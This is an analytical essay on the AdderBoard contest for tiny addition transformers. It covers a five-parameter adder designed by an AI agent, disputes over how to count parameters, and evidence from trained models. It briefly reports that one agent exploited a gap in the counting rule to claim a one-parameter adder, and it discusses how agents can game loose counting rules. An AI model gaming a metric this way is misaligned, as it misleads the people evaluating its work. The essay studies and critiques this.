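In N8python's weights, the first layer computes the carry by adding the two digits of the previous column, subtracting the answer digit just written, and checking whether the result is at least 1. The second layer adds the carry to the current pair of digits and subtracts 10 if the total is at least 10.

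### How the five-parameter adder works

The model that an agent designed in Ganesan's *Infinity Machine* combines a repeating positional code with the same test for carries, and saves further by placing the digits on a full circle. Ganesan lists its parameters:

| Parameter | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ω | 2π/10, or 36° | angle for one unit, in the embedding and in the final scores |
| λ | 60 | sharpness of attention |
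| κ | 30 | sharpness of the carry gate |
| β | 1.5ω | threshold of the carry gate |
| g | 2 | multiplier for the head that reads the current column |

The input lists the first number's digits starting with the units, then a zero, then the second number's digits in the same order, then another zero. The answer digits follow. The positional code repeats every 11 positions, so each answer digit has the same angle as the two input digits in its column.

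Head A attends one step ahead of the latest token, to the column about to be written. It averages that column's two digits, and g doubles the average to recover the sum. Head B attends to the latest token's column, which contains three digits: the previous pair, with sum s, and the answer digit o just written.

Comparing s with o reveals the carry. Let c be the carry that came into the previous column and C the carry that goes out of it, each 0 or 1. Column addition gives o = s + c − 10C, so

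s − o = 10C − c

If a carry is due, s − o is 10 or 9. If not, it is 0 or −1. Nothing in between can occur, however the digits fall. The gate turns this into a number close to 0 or 1 using the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x):

carry = σ(κ(ω(s − o)/3 − β))

| s − o | Carry due? | Input to σ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | 34.6 | 1 − 10^−15 |
| 9 | yes | 28.3 | 1 − 5 × 10^−13 |
| 0 | no | −28.3 | 5 × 10^−13 |
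| −1 | no | −34.6 | 10^−15 |

The threshold of 1.5 is exactly halfway between 0/3 and 9/3.

Ganesan's description doesn't explain the minus sign in (s − o)/3. Attention weights can't be negative, and the three digits have the same positional angle, so head B alone would give their plain average, (s + o)/3. No threshold on that average could detect a carry. With no carry coming in, a pair that sums to 10 produces a carry and has o = 0, so s + o = 10. Pairs that sum to 0 and 9 produce no carry, but their values of s + o are 0 and 18, on either side of 10.

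The likely explanation is that the latest token is itself o, and a transformer's residual connection passes it around the attention layer. Subtracting two-thirds of it gives (s + o)/3 − 2o/3 = (s − o)/3. N8python's model gets its minus sign from a negative weight on the latest token. If the five-parameter model does the same, it needs a factor of two-thirds, which a strict count might include as a sixth parameter. But Ganesan's counter, which is stricter than the board's, returned five.

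### One column, from digits to answer

In 76 + 85, the model has already added 6 and 5 in the units column and written 1. For the tens column, head B gets s = 11 and o = 1, so s − o = 10 and the carry is 1. Head A averages 7 and 8 to get 7.5, which is 270° at 36° per unit. Doubling gives 540°, and the carry adds 36°, for a total of 576°. This is the same direction as 216°, since a full turn is 360°.

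The model scores digit k by the cosine of the angle between this direction and 36k°:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 |

For a sum of 16, the model writes 6 without having to subtract 10, because ten steps of 36° make a full circle. In a parallel run, another agent designed a 6-parameter adder that handles the ten with a ReLU instead.

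In the hundreds column, s is 15 and o is 6, so s − o = 9 and a carry is needed again. Both hundreds digits are 0, the angle is 36°, and the model outputs 1, which completes 161.

The padding zeros handle both ends of the addition. At the units column, head B attends to the zeros, so there is no incoming carry. At the eleventh digit of the answer, head A attends to them, so the model outputs only the final carry.

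Liu guessed that a recurrent network, which keeps a running state, could add with fewer than 10 parameters, probably with one neuron for the digit and one for the carry. The five-parameter adder keeps no such state and has to rely on the digits it has already written.

### Is there room for a proof?

The calculation so far assumes that each head attends only to the right column. Each head always gives a little weight to the other columns too, and we can estimate how much from the stated constants.

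A sharpness of 60 most naturally means that the attention score is 60 times the cosine of the angle between two positional codes. On that reading, a matching position scores 60. A neighbouring column is 360°/11, or 32.7°, away and scores 60 × 0.841 = 50.5. With this 9.5-point gap, each position in a neighbouring column gets only 0.00007 times the weight of a matching one. Columns further away score at least 35 points less than a match, so their weight is negligible.

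The two neighbouring columns contain at most six positions, so together they receive about 0.0002 of head A's attention. Digits differ by at most 9, which limits the error in the average to 0.002 and the error in the doubled sum to 0.004. The model outputs the wrong digit only if this error exceeds 0.5, which is more than a hundred times that limit. For head B, leakage can shift (s − o)/3 by at most 0.0013, and the threshold is 1.5 away.

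Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic adds even smaller errors. If the code also divides scores by the square root of the number of coordinates in each key, as most transformers do, and the keys have two coordinates, the worst error in the sum rises to 0.064, still only an eighth of the error the model can tolerate. Without that division, the guarantee would fail at a sharpness of about 29, roughly half the value the agent chose.

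These margins support a proof for all 10^20 pairs by the column-by-column argument described earlier. Whenever the digits written so far are correct, s − o gives the correct carry to within 10^−12 and the angle is within 0.004 of a whole number of steps, so the next digit is also correct. The equation for s − o covers all 200 cases, so the proof doesn't require running them.

But this proof covers only the formulas. To extend it to the submitted program, someone has to confirm that the code computes those scores, produces the minus sign exactly and rounds as expected. Ganesan reports that the model scored perfectly on its tests and that its accuracy fell to zero when the agent replaced the weights with random ones, which suggests that the surrounding code wasn't doing the addition.

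A similar proof for the 36-parameter model would be more delicate, because its intermediate values run into the tens of billions and it can't tolerate an error of even half a unit.

### What the five-parameter adder leaves open

The board calls hand-coded weights a "constructive proof" that an architecture can represent addition. For the five-parameter adder, that means a one-layer model with a free positional code and a cosine in its final step can add ten-digit numbers with five stored values, under a rule that decides which constants count. The cosine handles the wrap-around at ten. An ordinary transformer would need extra weights for this, because it compares its final vector with the digit embeddings using only multiplication and addition.

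The construction doesn't show that five parameters is the minimum, and its formulas suggest that fewer would work. The carry gate would work at least as well with a sharpness of 60, so κ could share its value with λ. The threshold β only has to lie safely between 0 and 3ω, so it could equal ω. With both changes, the gate's input is −37.7 or lower when there is no carry and at least 75.4 when there is one. That leaves three distinct values (ω, 60 and 2), plus whatever produces the minus sign. On paper, the same design should work with three parameters by the board's count, but that wouldn't show whether two are enough.

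The construction also doesn't show that training would find these weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would affect the error. At an input of 28.3, the slope of the sigmoid is about 5 × 10^−13, so training would get almost no signal about where to put the threshold. Starting with a soft gate and sharpening it gradually might work, but this would need to be tested. Litzenberger has similar doubts about his own design. He expects its very large output scores to make training unstable, and hardly anyone trains in 64-bit arithmetic.

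Some of the same ideas appear in trained adders. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* describes a model that places digits on an arc, averages the two digits of a column and detects a carry when their sum reaches 10. As in Zarechnev's model, the designer built the arc into the architecture, so training only had to fit the arc's three parameters. This is weaker evidence than if training had arrived at a curve from a free table of digit vectors.

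Researchers have found circles in large language models too, so the circle may look like a clue to how those models add. Subhash reports in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that these models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles of several periods with a straight line, and add by a process similar to adding angles on a clock face. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, the researchers verified each step causally and the results held in three models. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with circular representations and can be used to count months as well as add numbers.

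The evidence for those claims comes from examining and intervening in the language models themselves. A hand-coded adder could not have supplied that evidence. Litzenberger's model and the five-parameter model give the same answers, but the first keeps a total in the billions and the second uses angles to add one column at a time. Knowing that a language model adds correctly wouldn't tell us which of these it resembled, if either. The helix differs from both. It represents a whole number with several periods at once, while the five-parameter model uses one circle for one digit.

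## How the rules for counting parameters change the record

Litzenberger's running-total adder has between about 12 and 95 parameters, depending on what counts as one. In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, he works through the options. Leaving out the identity mappings lowers the total from 95 to 36. Using one dimension of the digit embeddings again for the candidate digits lowers it to 28, mixing two positional schemes lowers it to about 22, and ignoring the embeddings lowers it to about 12. Some of these steps change the design a little, but most of the fall from 95 to 12 comes from no longer counting numbers that the model still needs.

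### What AdderBoard counts

AdderBoard counts a shared value once. It counts learned positional encodings but not fixed ones, such as sine waves. Papailiopoulos bases this exemption on the convention in the original transformer paper.

The exemption hardly matters for a large model, but it can save a tiny adder more parameters than the rest of the model uses. Zarechnev's 57-parameter model encodes positions with fixed sine waves, which add nothing to its count. An adder that reads 22 tokens and writes 11 has 33 positions, so a learned table with only two numbers per position would add 66 parameters, more than Zarechnev's whole model has.

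Paradigm's software instead counts all weights, trainable or frozen, plus any buffers, which are tables that a model stores but does not train. Under that rule, the same sine waves add 66 parameters if the code keeps them in a buffer and none if the code recalculates them each time. Buffers of true/false values are exempt, presumably because transformers often use one to hide future tokens. But a row of true/false values can encode any number in binary, so the rule as written would let an entrant store weights without adding to the count.

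Paradigm counts parameters automatically. AdderBoard's documentation lists accuracy, a pass or fail result, and timing as the outputs of its checking script, but not the parameter count, so a person has to determine the count.

### Zeros, repeated values and ranges

Litzenberger argues that zeros aren't parameters because a designer can specify them by leaving them out. In *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers*, a Hacker News thread about the board, ks2048 (2026) noticed that Litzenberger's code contains a 14 × 5 embedding table and suggested that one could count all 70 entries. Litzenberger replied that most of them are zero and that a sparse table with 14 parameters would do the same job.

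Counting only the 14 numbers placed in a model with 70 possible positions leaves out the information about where they go. Anyone rebuilding the model needs that information too. Picking 14 positions out of 70 takes about 47 bits, which is more than a 32-bit weight can hold.

Repeated values are harder to count because "unique" can mean either that one stored number is used in several places or that several stored numbers are equal. Paradigm's software compares memory addresses, so two separate copies of the number 1 count twice. According to the comments in *TinyAdder*, a value that the code copies to many outputs counts as one parameter.

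The difference matters little for a hand-coded model, because the designer can store the value 1 once and use it for every weight equal to 1. Training moves separate weights to different values, so the designer of a trained model normally has to decide beforehand which weights will share a value. The counting rule may therefore account for part of the gap between the board's best hand-coded adder (10 parameters) and its best trained one (62), in addition to the difficulty of learning.

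The count also depends on how the rules treat ranges. A model that represents each digit by its own value needs the numbers from 0 to 9. These count as ten parameters if the model stores each number, two if it stores a starting point and a step, and none if the code calls *arange*, a standard function that generates evenly spaced numbers. Litzenberger remarks that leaving ranges uncounted, combined with counting only unique values, makes the total "almost arbitrarily small".

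He also built a nine-parameter version that does this. According to the comments in its code, it stretches the rules because it shares values aggressively and uses *arange*, but once the code has arranged the nine numbers into weight matrices, the model performs only standard transformer operations. Nine parameters would have beaten the record of 10, but the April 2026 board lists Litzenberger at 36.

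### Settings, constants and structure

Litzenberger's model gets all its place values from a single number, the ALiBi slope of log 10. He leaves the slope out of his count of 36 parameters, though he says it arguably belongs there. The 10- and 12-parameter entries depend similarly on a rotary code with a period of 19. The 62-parameter trained model uses a base of 3 for its rotary code, while large models commonly use 10,000 or more.

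People usually call such numbers hyperparameters, settings that the designer chooses before training finds the weights. In a hand-coded model the designer chooses the weights too, so this distinction is no reason to count weights but not hyperparameters. Counting one such setting would add less than 2% to the size of a 62-parameter model and 10% to that of a 10-parameter one.

Constants in the code raise the same problem more sharply. Multiplying by 60 has the same effect whether the 60 is stored in a list of weights or written in a formula. AdderBoard forbids addition-specific control flow inside the model, but its counting rule doesn't mention constants. One of Ganesan's agents used that gap to report a one-parameter adder. Ganesan's counter includes constants that act as weights, but its total of five for the adder described earlier leaves out the positional period of 11 and the one-column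 step between the two attention heads.

A designer can also move work out of the weights and into the input format. In AdderBoard's transformers, attention normally has to line up the digits, but Liu's 181-parameter model receives the two digits of a column at the same position, so they are already aligned.

Liu's model has two blocks, each with a short convolution (a weighted sum over three neighbouring positions) followed by a small feedforward network, and it uses no attention. Digits go in and come out as plain numbers, so the model needs no embedding table. After training, the first convolution had nearly equal weights for the two digits of a column, and its weights for successive columns were roughly in the ratio 1:10:100, which is the pattern Liu had worked out by hand.

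The model isn't eligible under AdderBoard's rules because it lacks self-attention. Liu concedes that the construction "might be a bit cheating" because it fits the task so closely, but argues that a good researcher, human or AI, should search over architectures as well as tune a fixed one. Liu also points out that short convolutions suit other problems with local structure, such as the motion of planets, and that a model could use both convolution and self-attention layers.

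That is a reasonable defence of the model as research. It doesn't make 181 comparable with the 1,644 parameters of Codex's original entry, which had to meet the attention rule. (Codex's entry also got some help from its input format, which turns pairs of digits into single tokens.)

### Ten, six or five

On 16 April 2026, an entrant called lokimorty held AdderBoard's hand-coded record with 10 parameters. In October, Ganesan reported a 5-parameter model that an agent had designed on the 19th, and gave the best previous result as "6 (disputed), 10 strict".

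Ganesan submitted that 5-parameter model to the board as pull request #101, a formal proposal to change the table. The model met the accuracy requirement in the board's own checking script with three different random seeds, but the October paper reports no decision on the submission. So as of October 2026, the record is 10 parameters by the strict count of earlier entries, 6 if the disputed entry stands, and 5 if the board accepts Ganesan's model and count.

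The comparison between 5 and 10 also assumes that the same counter produced both numbers. If Ganesan's counter found a constant in lokimorty's code that had not been counted, the older model's count would rise above 10 and the new model's lead would grow.

### Five weights in one number

All these disputes arise because a parameter can have any number of digits. A designer can take any finite list of weights, each with finitely many digits, and string their digits together into a single number. In principle, then, any model with such weights needs only one parameter.

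The five-parameter adder shows how easy this is. Written with two digits each, its attention sharpness, gate sharpness, multiplier, threshold (in tenths of a unit) and angle (in degrees) are 60, 30, 02, 15 and 36. Together they make

6,030,021,536

A single 64-bit number can hold all five values exactly. The code divides it by powers of 100 to recover them, then runs the same adder. Under a literal reading of AdderBoard's counting rule, the model now has one parameter, although it contains the same information as before and needs extra code to unpack it.

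People usually want "smallest" to mean something closer to description length, the number of bits in the shortest complete set of instructions for rebuilding the model. Packing doesn't reduce this number. Moving a constant from the weights into the code doesn't either, because the instructions have to include the code.

### Three other rules

Suppose three entrants submit the five-parameter adder in different forms. One stores five separate weights, another stores the packed number, and the third stores only the angle and writes the other four values into the code. Their sizes under AdderBoard's count and three alternatives are as follows, with each value from 0 to 99 taking 7 bits.

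| Rule | Five separate weights | One packed weight | One weight, four constants in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique stored values | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Bits of weights | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Characters of code plus weights, beyond the shared code | 14 | about 42 | about 14 |
| Same code also adds in base 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Same code also adds without carrying | yes | yes | no |

Counting bits removes the reward for packing values into fewer parameters, since 33 bits is almost the same as 35. It still leaves out constants written in the code, so the third version wins easily.

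Counting also requires a decision about precision. At 64 bits each, Litzenberger's 36 parameters take 2,304 bits, while the 62 parameters of the best trained model would take only 1,984 at the ordinary 32 bits. Litzenberger could object that his model needs 64-bit arithmetic only for its running total, and that many of its weights, such as 1 and −1, fit in a couple of bits. Whether to count the precision of the weights or of the arithmetic is also a matter of convention.

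**Counting code and weights together** removes the advantage of both tricks. The list "60,30,2,1.5,36" is 14 characters long whether it appears in the code or the weights. Packing it saves four characters, but the code to unpack it adds about thirty. A larger contest, Parameter Golf, limits code and compressed weights to a combined 16 MB.

This rule also causes problems for a tiny adder, because the transformer's code is far longer than its weights and shorter variable names could decide the ranking. The result depends too on the programming language and what its libraries provide. In theory, switching languages changes every description length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount is negligible for a large model but could easily exceed the entire length of an adder. The contest would still need a rule about what counts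 as a transformer, because the shortest Python program that adds two numbers just uses the plus operator.

Requiring the same code to do another task with different weights targets structure that the designer built in for addition. AdderBoard already applies a version of this test to the decoding code. Whether that test also covers formulas inside the model depends on interpretation.

If it does, the outcome depends on the choice of task. If the angle is changed to 45° and the vocabulary to the digits 0 to 7, all three versions add in base 8, so this task wouldn't expose the constants in the code. Adding without carrying would expose them. In the version with five separate weights, a designer can raise the threshold until the carry gate never opens. In the version with the packed weight, the same change turns 6,030,021,536 into 6,030,029,936. In the third version, the threshold is a constant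 in the code, so the designer can't raise it without changing the code.

If the task is changed to copying the first number and ignoring the second, all three versions fail, including the honest one, because their formulas treat the two numbers alike whatever the weights. Passing would take a more general architecture, which would need more weights. The stricter the organisers make this test, the closer the contest comes to requiring an ordinary transformer with every matrix entry counted, and someone still has to choose the tasks.

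### What a record says about an agent

When an agent reports the smallest adder yet, a program can check the addition, and a proof can sometimes show that it is correct for every pair of numbers. To confirm that the adder is the smallest, a person must first write down what counts as a parameter, then read the submission for constants and built-in structure, and recount the previous record the same way. A program can do the counting, as Paradigm's software does, but only after someone has decided what it should look for.

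A loose counting rule matters more for agents than for a hobbyist's entry, because an agent can improve its score by finding loopholes. Reclassifying four weights as constants takes far less work than inventing a better carry gate, and it improves the score more under AdderBoard's literal count. Anyone who uses these contests to compare agents should fix the counting rule before the runs begin and ask each agent to list every number its model depends on, wherever it is stored.

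Large improvements are fairly robust to disputes over how to count parameters. Claude Code's first adder had 6,080 parameters, and Litzenberger's has 95 even when every non-zero entry counts, so no sensible rule would reverse their order. But a drop from 10 parameters to 9 could easily result from a change in the counting rules alone.

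## Trained adders: what the training experiments support

Trained adders test whether training can find weights that work, a question hand-coded adders leave open. The trained entries on the April 2026 version of AdderBoard range from 6,080 parameters, in Claude Code's model, down to 62. In March, Zarechnev, who credits Claude as co-author, described a 57-parameter model, but the April board still lists an earlier 67-parameter version.

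### How entrants removed parameters

The first parameter savings came from narrower models, which use fewer numbers in each token's vector. Claude Code's adder has two layers and a width of 16. The 777-parameter entry has one layer and a width of 7. The next three entries (512, 491 and 456 parameters) kept that width but used low-rank factors, which replace a matrix with the product of two smaller ones. For example, a 7 × 14 matrix has 98 parameters, while a 7 × 3 matrix and a 3 × 14 matrix have 63 in total. The product is less flexible than a full matrix because all its rows are mixtures of the same three rows.

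Low-rank factors stop helping as models get narrower. At width 3, a weight matrix has rank 3 at most, so splitting it into rank-3 factors only adds parameters. The smallest trained entries rely on shared weights instead. In the 62-parameter model, one matrix produces both keys and values, and the attention output reuses the query matrix with its rows and columns swapped.

They also replace tables with formulas. For example, a three-parameter arc of digits replaces a table of 20 numbers. In Zarechnev's 57-parameter model, the arc spans 69°, with 7.7° between neighbouring digits. An earlier version allowed an ellipse, with separate horizontal and vertical radii. Training made the two radii almost equal (their ratio was 1.005), so Zarechnev merged them.

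But training may not find a circle if the designer leaves the digit vectors to be learned. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) fine-tuned a language model of 11,856 parameters on modular arithmetic with an ordinary table of digit vectors. The table didn't form the clean circle that researchers had found in a larger model, and how close it came to a circle had almost no relation to whether the model learned to add.

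### MicroAdder's twelve reductions

Zarechnev started from another entrant's 242-parameter design, which has one layer, two attention heads and a width of 6. At each step he imposed a new constraint, trained a model under it, and required all 10,010 test answers to be right.

| Parameters after the step | Change | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| 226 | A spiral formula replaces 30 learned position values | 16 |
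| 214 | Rank-2 factors in the attention output | 12 |
| 203 | Simpler position correction, fixed end marker | 11 |
| 187 | One matrix for queries and keys | 16 |
| 170 | Two dimensions per digit instead of three | 17 |
| 133 | Width 5, one head, 10 tokens instead of 14, digits from a formula | 37 |
| 100 | Rank-1 attention output, no constants added in the feedforward layer | 33 |
| 78 | Shared normalization, shared value and output weights, no position correction | 22 |
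| 75 | Positions of the plus sign and end marker fixed at zero | 3 |
| 74 | Circle instead of ellipse, new training schedule | 1 |
| 67 | Fixed spiral, smaller queries and keys | 7 |
| 57 | Feedforward layer reuses the output matrix | 10 |

Some of these need a compensating change. If queries and keys share a matrix, the attention score between two positions is the same in both directions, but an adder has to attend from the column it has just written to the next one. Zarechnev's model therefore rotates the queries relative to the keys by a trained angle, 28° in the final version. This takes one parameter instead of the twelve a separate key matrix would need.

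Zarechnev chose many of the constraints by looking for redundancy in the weights of the previous model. In the 74-parameter model, for example, one of the five rows of the query matrix was close to zero, so he removed it. This method was not always reliable. He fixed the four values of the position spiral because the trained values were near round numbers, but only the radius (3.56, fixed at 3.5) and the slope (0.17, fixed at 0.15) were close to the numbers he chose. He set the other two, a phase of −25° and an offset of −2.55, to 0. Training still succeeded, presumably because other weights adapted.

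In another case, one matrix could do the jobs of both the value and output matrices, although inspecting the trained weights had made this seem unlikely. The two matrices had a cosine similarity of −0.30, where 1 would mean they were alike. Trained weights are one solution to a problem, and a model trained under a new constraint may find a different one.

Like shared normalization, a rank-1 attention output failed at 170 parameters, with 0.08% accuracy, and worked at 74. Zarechnev concludes that designers have to retest every assumption at each size. That may be right, but his table of failures gives no seed counts. If only about one seed in ten trained successfully, as he reports for the 75-parameter version, a good design tried on three seeds would fail on all of them 73% of the time. Some constraints may have failed at the larger size because of unlucky seeds, or because they needed the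 better training schedule that came later.

The largest single saving has a similar problem. Zarechnev credits it to using one attention head instead of two, but the same step also narrowed the model, shrank its vocabulary and replaced the digit table, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing a head.

### Practice on long carries and the sudden jump

Long carry chains are rare, so Zarechnev's later models start training on a mixture with 80% carry-heavy examples. This share falls steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. An earlier schedule started at 30% and removed the extra carry-heavy examples whenever token accuracy exceeded 90%. At high carry shares, that rule caused a cycle in which accuracy fell, the extra examples returned, accuracy rose, and the examples were removed again.

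In a typical run, the model gets 50–70% of tokens right during the first 20,000 steps but almost no complete sums. Then its accuracy on complete sums climbs past 90% within a few thousand steps. Zarechnev calls this grokking. Ootani uses the word more strictly, for a network that first fits its training examples perfectly and only much later, and suddenly, gets unseen examples right. MicroAdder doesn't fit its training examples perfectly first, so the word applies only loosely.

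Zarechnev describes the early phase as memorization, but a few dozen parameters can't store many of the 10^20 possible sums. The figures fit a model that has learned to add each column but not yet to carry. Such a model always gets the units digit right and the other ten about half the time, for an average of 55% of the digits. It gets a whole sum right only when no column carries, which happens in 0.55^10, or 0.25%, of random pairs. If it then learns to take a carry from the column immediately to the right, it gets 96% of digits and 65% of sums right, which would account for most of the jump.

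One of Zarechnev's failed experiments also fits this reading. With one unit in the feedforward layer instead of two, the model stopped improving at 60% token accuracy, about what an adder that ignores carries would score.

*67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* puts the jump near step 46,000 for the 67-parameter model, and Zarechnev puts it at step 44,000 for the 57-parameter one. Both jumps come within about a thousand steps of the end of the carry-heavy practice. The change in the training data may be what lets the model settle, in which case the jump is less spontaneous than "grokking" suggests. An easy test would be to move the end of the practice period and see whether the jump moves with it.

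### Three seeds out of three

Zarechnev credits the new schedule with raising the share of random seeds that succeed to 100%. The earlier rate, about one in ten, was for the 75-parameter model, while the 100% comes from three seeds of the 74-parameter model.

This is decent evidence that something improved. If exactly one of ten old runs succeeded, then four of the thirteen runs succeeded in total. If the old and new setups were equally good, the chance that all three new runs would be among those four is 1.4%. This assumes that nobody picked the three new runs from a larger number. Zarechnev lists the three seeds (45214, 71046 and 78988) in his code repository but doesn't say there how he chose them.

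It is much weaker evidence about what caused the improvement, because three things changed at once: the share of carry-heavy examples, the rule for withdrawing them, and the shape of the digit curve. The curve probably mattered least, since the ellipse was already almost a circle. Separate trials would be needed to distinguish the effects of the other two.

Three successes also don't establish a rate of 100%. As noted earlier, they are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. Ten successes out of ten would raise that limit to 74%, and thirty out of thirty to 90%. Thirty runs of the 57-parameter model would take about two and a half hours on Zarechnev's hardware. He names only one working seed for that model, 777, and only one for the 67-parameter model, a seed that had already worked at 74 parameters. The record model therefore shows that training can succeed at 57 parameters, but it is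 almost no evidence of how often. Zarechnev calls his paper "a weekend project", and it is unusually well documented for one, but its abstract also describes the result as reproducible.

Ootani's study shows that results from a few seeds can mislead. Ootani, who used AI agents to help run and analyse the experiments, counted a run as a success if it reached 70% accuracy on unseen inputs. On one task, none of three pilot runs succeeded, but three of ten did in the larger trial. Even with ten seeds, the success rate is uncertain by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points in either direction.

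Over 300 seeds, the success rate was similar with one processor thread (25%) and with four (27%), although early runs had also suggested that using more threads cut it from 95% to 55%. But 49 of the seeds succeeded with one thread count and failed with the other, because the number of threads changes the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. If MicroAdder is equally sensitive, someone could run seed 777 correctly on a different machine and still get a failure.

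Training settings also matter. Ootani varied weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, and found a success rate of 20% with none, 90% with a moderate amount and 0% with a large amount. Papailiopoulos lists the 62-parameter record holder as trained without weight decay, so the best setting for one small model may not be the best for another.

One of Ootani's experiments is a good template for separating causes. A single model trained on 160 examples of a compound task, (a × b + c × d) mod 10, failed with all ten seeds. Two specialists, one for multiplication and one for addition, split 160 examples between them and succeeded with all ten. The specialists had two advantages: they saw the intermediate answers, and their examples covered 80% of the possible inputs to the smaller tasks, compared with 1.6% for the compound one. Ootani then trained another single model to write out the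 intermediate answers too. It still failed every time, which left coverage as the likely cause. The equivalent for MicroAdder would be to test each of the two carry shares with each of the two withdrawal rules, which would take forty runs at ten seeds each.

Even a successful training run may not produce an exact adder. *NCPU* (2026) reports exhaustive tests of a different kind of adder, in which a trained rule repeatedly updates a grid. Of thirteen 4-bit adders, eleven were right on all 256 possible input pairs and two failed on one pair each. The two 8-bit adders failed on 7 and 6 of 65,536 pairs. A test of 10,000 random pairs would miss all the errors of either 8-bit adder more than a third of the time. The adders also fail to hold correct sums once the grid runs for more steps than it did in training.

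### Limits that later models broke

Both the board and MicroAdder draw general lessons from these experiments, and most of the ones that later work could test did badly.

| Claim | Source | Evidence | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drops sharply at about 800 parameters | Papailiopoulos | Several entrants saw the drop | 17 trained entries qualify with fewer than 800 |
| Width 7 is the best choice for early trained models | Papailiopoulos | Independent teams converged on it | Every trained entry below 456 parameters is narrower, and the leader has width 3 |
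| Rank-3 factors are the key trick for trained models | Papailiopoulos | Entries between 512 and 262 parameters | No trained entry below 262 lists them |
| One layer beats two at equal size | Papailiopoulos | 18 of 19 trained entries have one layer | Still open, as the only two-layer entry has 6,080 parameters |
| Representing addition takes 36–40 parameters | Zarechnev | Three hand-coded models | Hand-coded models have 10 and 5 |
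| A one-layer model can't pass carries through its earlier outputs | Zarechnev | An argument about the order of tokens | A later section of the same write-up contradicts it, and the 5-parameter adder does it |
| Detecting a carry takes two hidden units | Zarechnev | A one-unit version failed | The 5-parameter adder uses one gate, of a different type |

The models that entrants were shrinking at the time probably did stop working near 800 parameters, but they were one family of designs trained in a particular way. Even among the successful entries, size alone doesn't determine accuracy, since the 95-parameter model scores 99.03% and an 89-parameter model by the same entrant scores 100%. Ootani had a similar failure on the compound task. All ten seeds failed when training covered about 8% of the possible inputs, but the same model learned the task almost perfectly when training covered 40%.

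Papailiopoulos worded the claim about width more carefully, limiting it to early models, and later entries don't contradict it. The notes still include the cliff, although the table above them contains 17 exceptions to it.

The mistake about carries is the most instructive, because the correct answer follows from the input format. Zarechnev argues that the model hasn't yet generated the outputs it would need. That would be true of a model that writes the leading digit first, but MicroAdder starts with the units. When he later says that the 57-parameter model does pass carries along through its earlier outputs, he treats it as a surprising discovery of the training process.

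He may be right, but the claim needs its own test. In 57 + 45, the 0 in the tens place is enough to determine that there is a carry. Suppose we replace that 0 with a 9 before the model writes the hundreds digit. A model that uses its own output would write 0, because a 9 means there was no carry, while one that uses only the input digits would still write 1.

None of these errors makes the adders worse. The 57-parameter model got its 10,010 sums right regardless of what its designer believed about how it carries, and the 777-parameter entry still qualifies even though its width turned out not to be special.

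The contest exposed the false lower limits on size fairly quickly because entrants compete to get below them. Explanations don't get this scrutiny, since disproving a rival's account of carrying doesn't earn a place on the leaderboard. The error in this account came to light only because the same document contradicts it and someone else's adder happens to be a counterexample.

### Why 10 against 62 is not the cost of learning

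Papailiopoulos attributes the gap between the 10-parameter and 62-parameter records to the fact that a hand-coded model doesn't have to be one that training can find. Zarechnev quantifies the same idea by dividing 57 by 40, the size of one of the hand-coded models. He calls the result, 1.43, the overhead of training without knowing the solution in advance.

The overhead becomes 5.7 with the 10-parameter record as the baseline and 11.4 with Ganesan's 5-parameter model, although training didn't get any harder in between. The ratio had also fallen from 1.85 to 1.43 as Zarechnev's own models shrank from 74 parameters to 57, mostly because he found more weights to fix or share.

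Each record is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so the true gap could be smaller than the difference between them. If both are counted by the same rule, the smallest trainable adder can't be smaller than the smallest possible one, because any adder that can be trained is also a possible adder. If training can succeed with 57 parameters, the true gap is between 0 and 56. The two records also influence each other; for example, Zarechnev took the idea of rotating queries from a hand-coded adder.

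Liu gives more direct reasons to think that a trained model needs more parameters than a hand-built one. He estimates that a hand-built version of his convolutional design would need around ten parameters, but the model he trained has 181. He explains that weights in the ratio 1:10:100 are hard to learn and that ReLU units can die, which means that they output 0 for every input and so get no signal that would change them. But the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure how many extra parameters training requires either, because there is no sign that 181 is the smallest size that works, and the hand-built estimate relies on the short carry window that would fail the 99% test.

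A proper measurement would start from one architecture with a known hand-coded solution and train it from many random seeds. If too few runs succeeded, the experimenter would add parameters until, say, half of them did. The definition of a trainable size has to include the success rate, because a size that works once in a hundred tries is much less trainable than one that works every time. Starting some runs close to the hand-coded weights would also help. If those runs stay near the weights but runs from random seeds never reach them, the difficulty is in finding the solution. If the nearby runs drift away, the solution is unstable under training, and more seeds won't help.

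## What the public leaderboard shows about agents and people

AdderBoard grew out of an experiment called "Addition Under Pressure", in which Papailiopoulos gave Claude Code and Codex the same prompt to train the smallest adder they could. Claude Code's 6,080-parameter model got every test sum right, and Codex's 1,644-parameter model scored 99.04%.

### One prompt, two adders

*How Small Can a Transformer Get?*, an article from Data Party THU, a platform run by Tsinghua University's Big Data Research Center, summarises the prompt. The agents had to train an ordinary autoregressive transformer from scratch. They could write code to convert the two numbers into tokens and the output tokens back into a number, but that code couldn't contain anything learned, and the model couldn't call a calculator. They also had to hand in their training settings, training curves and a full log of what they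 had tried and why.

The budget was one machine with limited graphics memory and limited time, and the summary gives no figures for either. It also lists "manual monitoring and hyper-parameter adjustment" as a constraint. This could mean that the agents had to watch their own training runs instead of launching automated searches, or that a person helped, in which case the agents deserve much less credit.

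Claude Code kept its model generic and varied the size systematically. According to the board's notes, it found a sharp transition at a width of 16, the width it submitted. Codex instead changed the input so that each token stands for a pair of digits. Data Party THU describes this as encoding both numbers into a single token, which suggests that each pair holds the two digits of one column. If so, the digits arrive already lined up, which leaves less for attention to do. However, this requires a bigger vocabulary. There are 100 possible pairs, so storing even two values per token would take 200 parameters.

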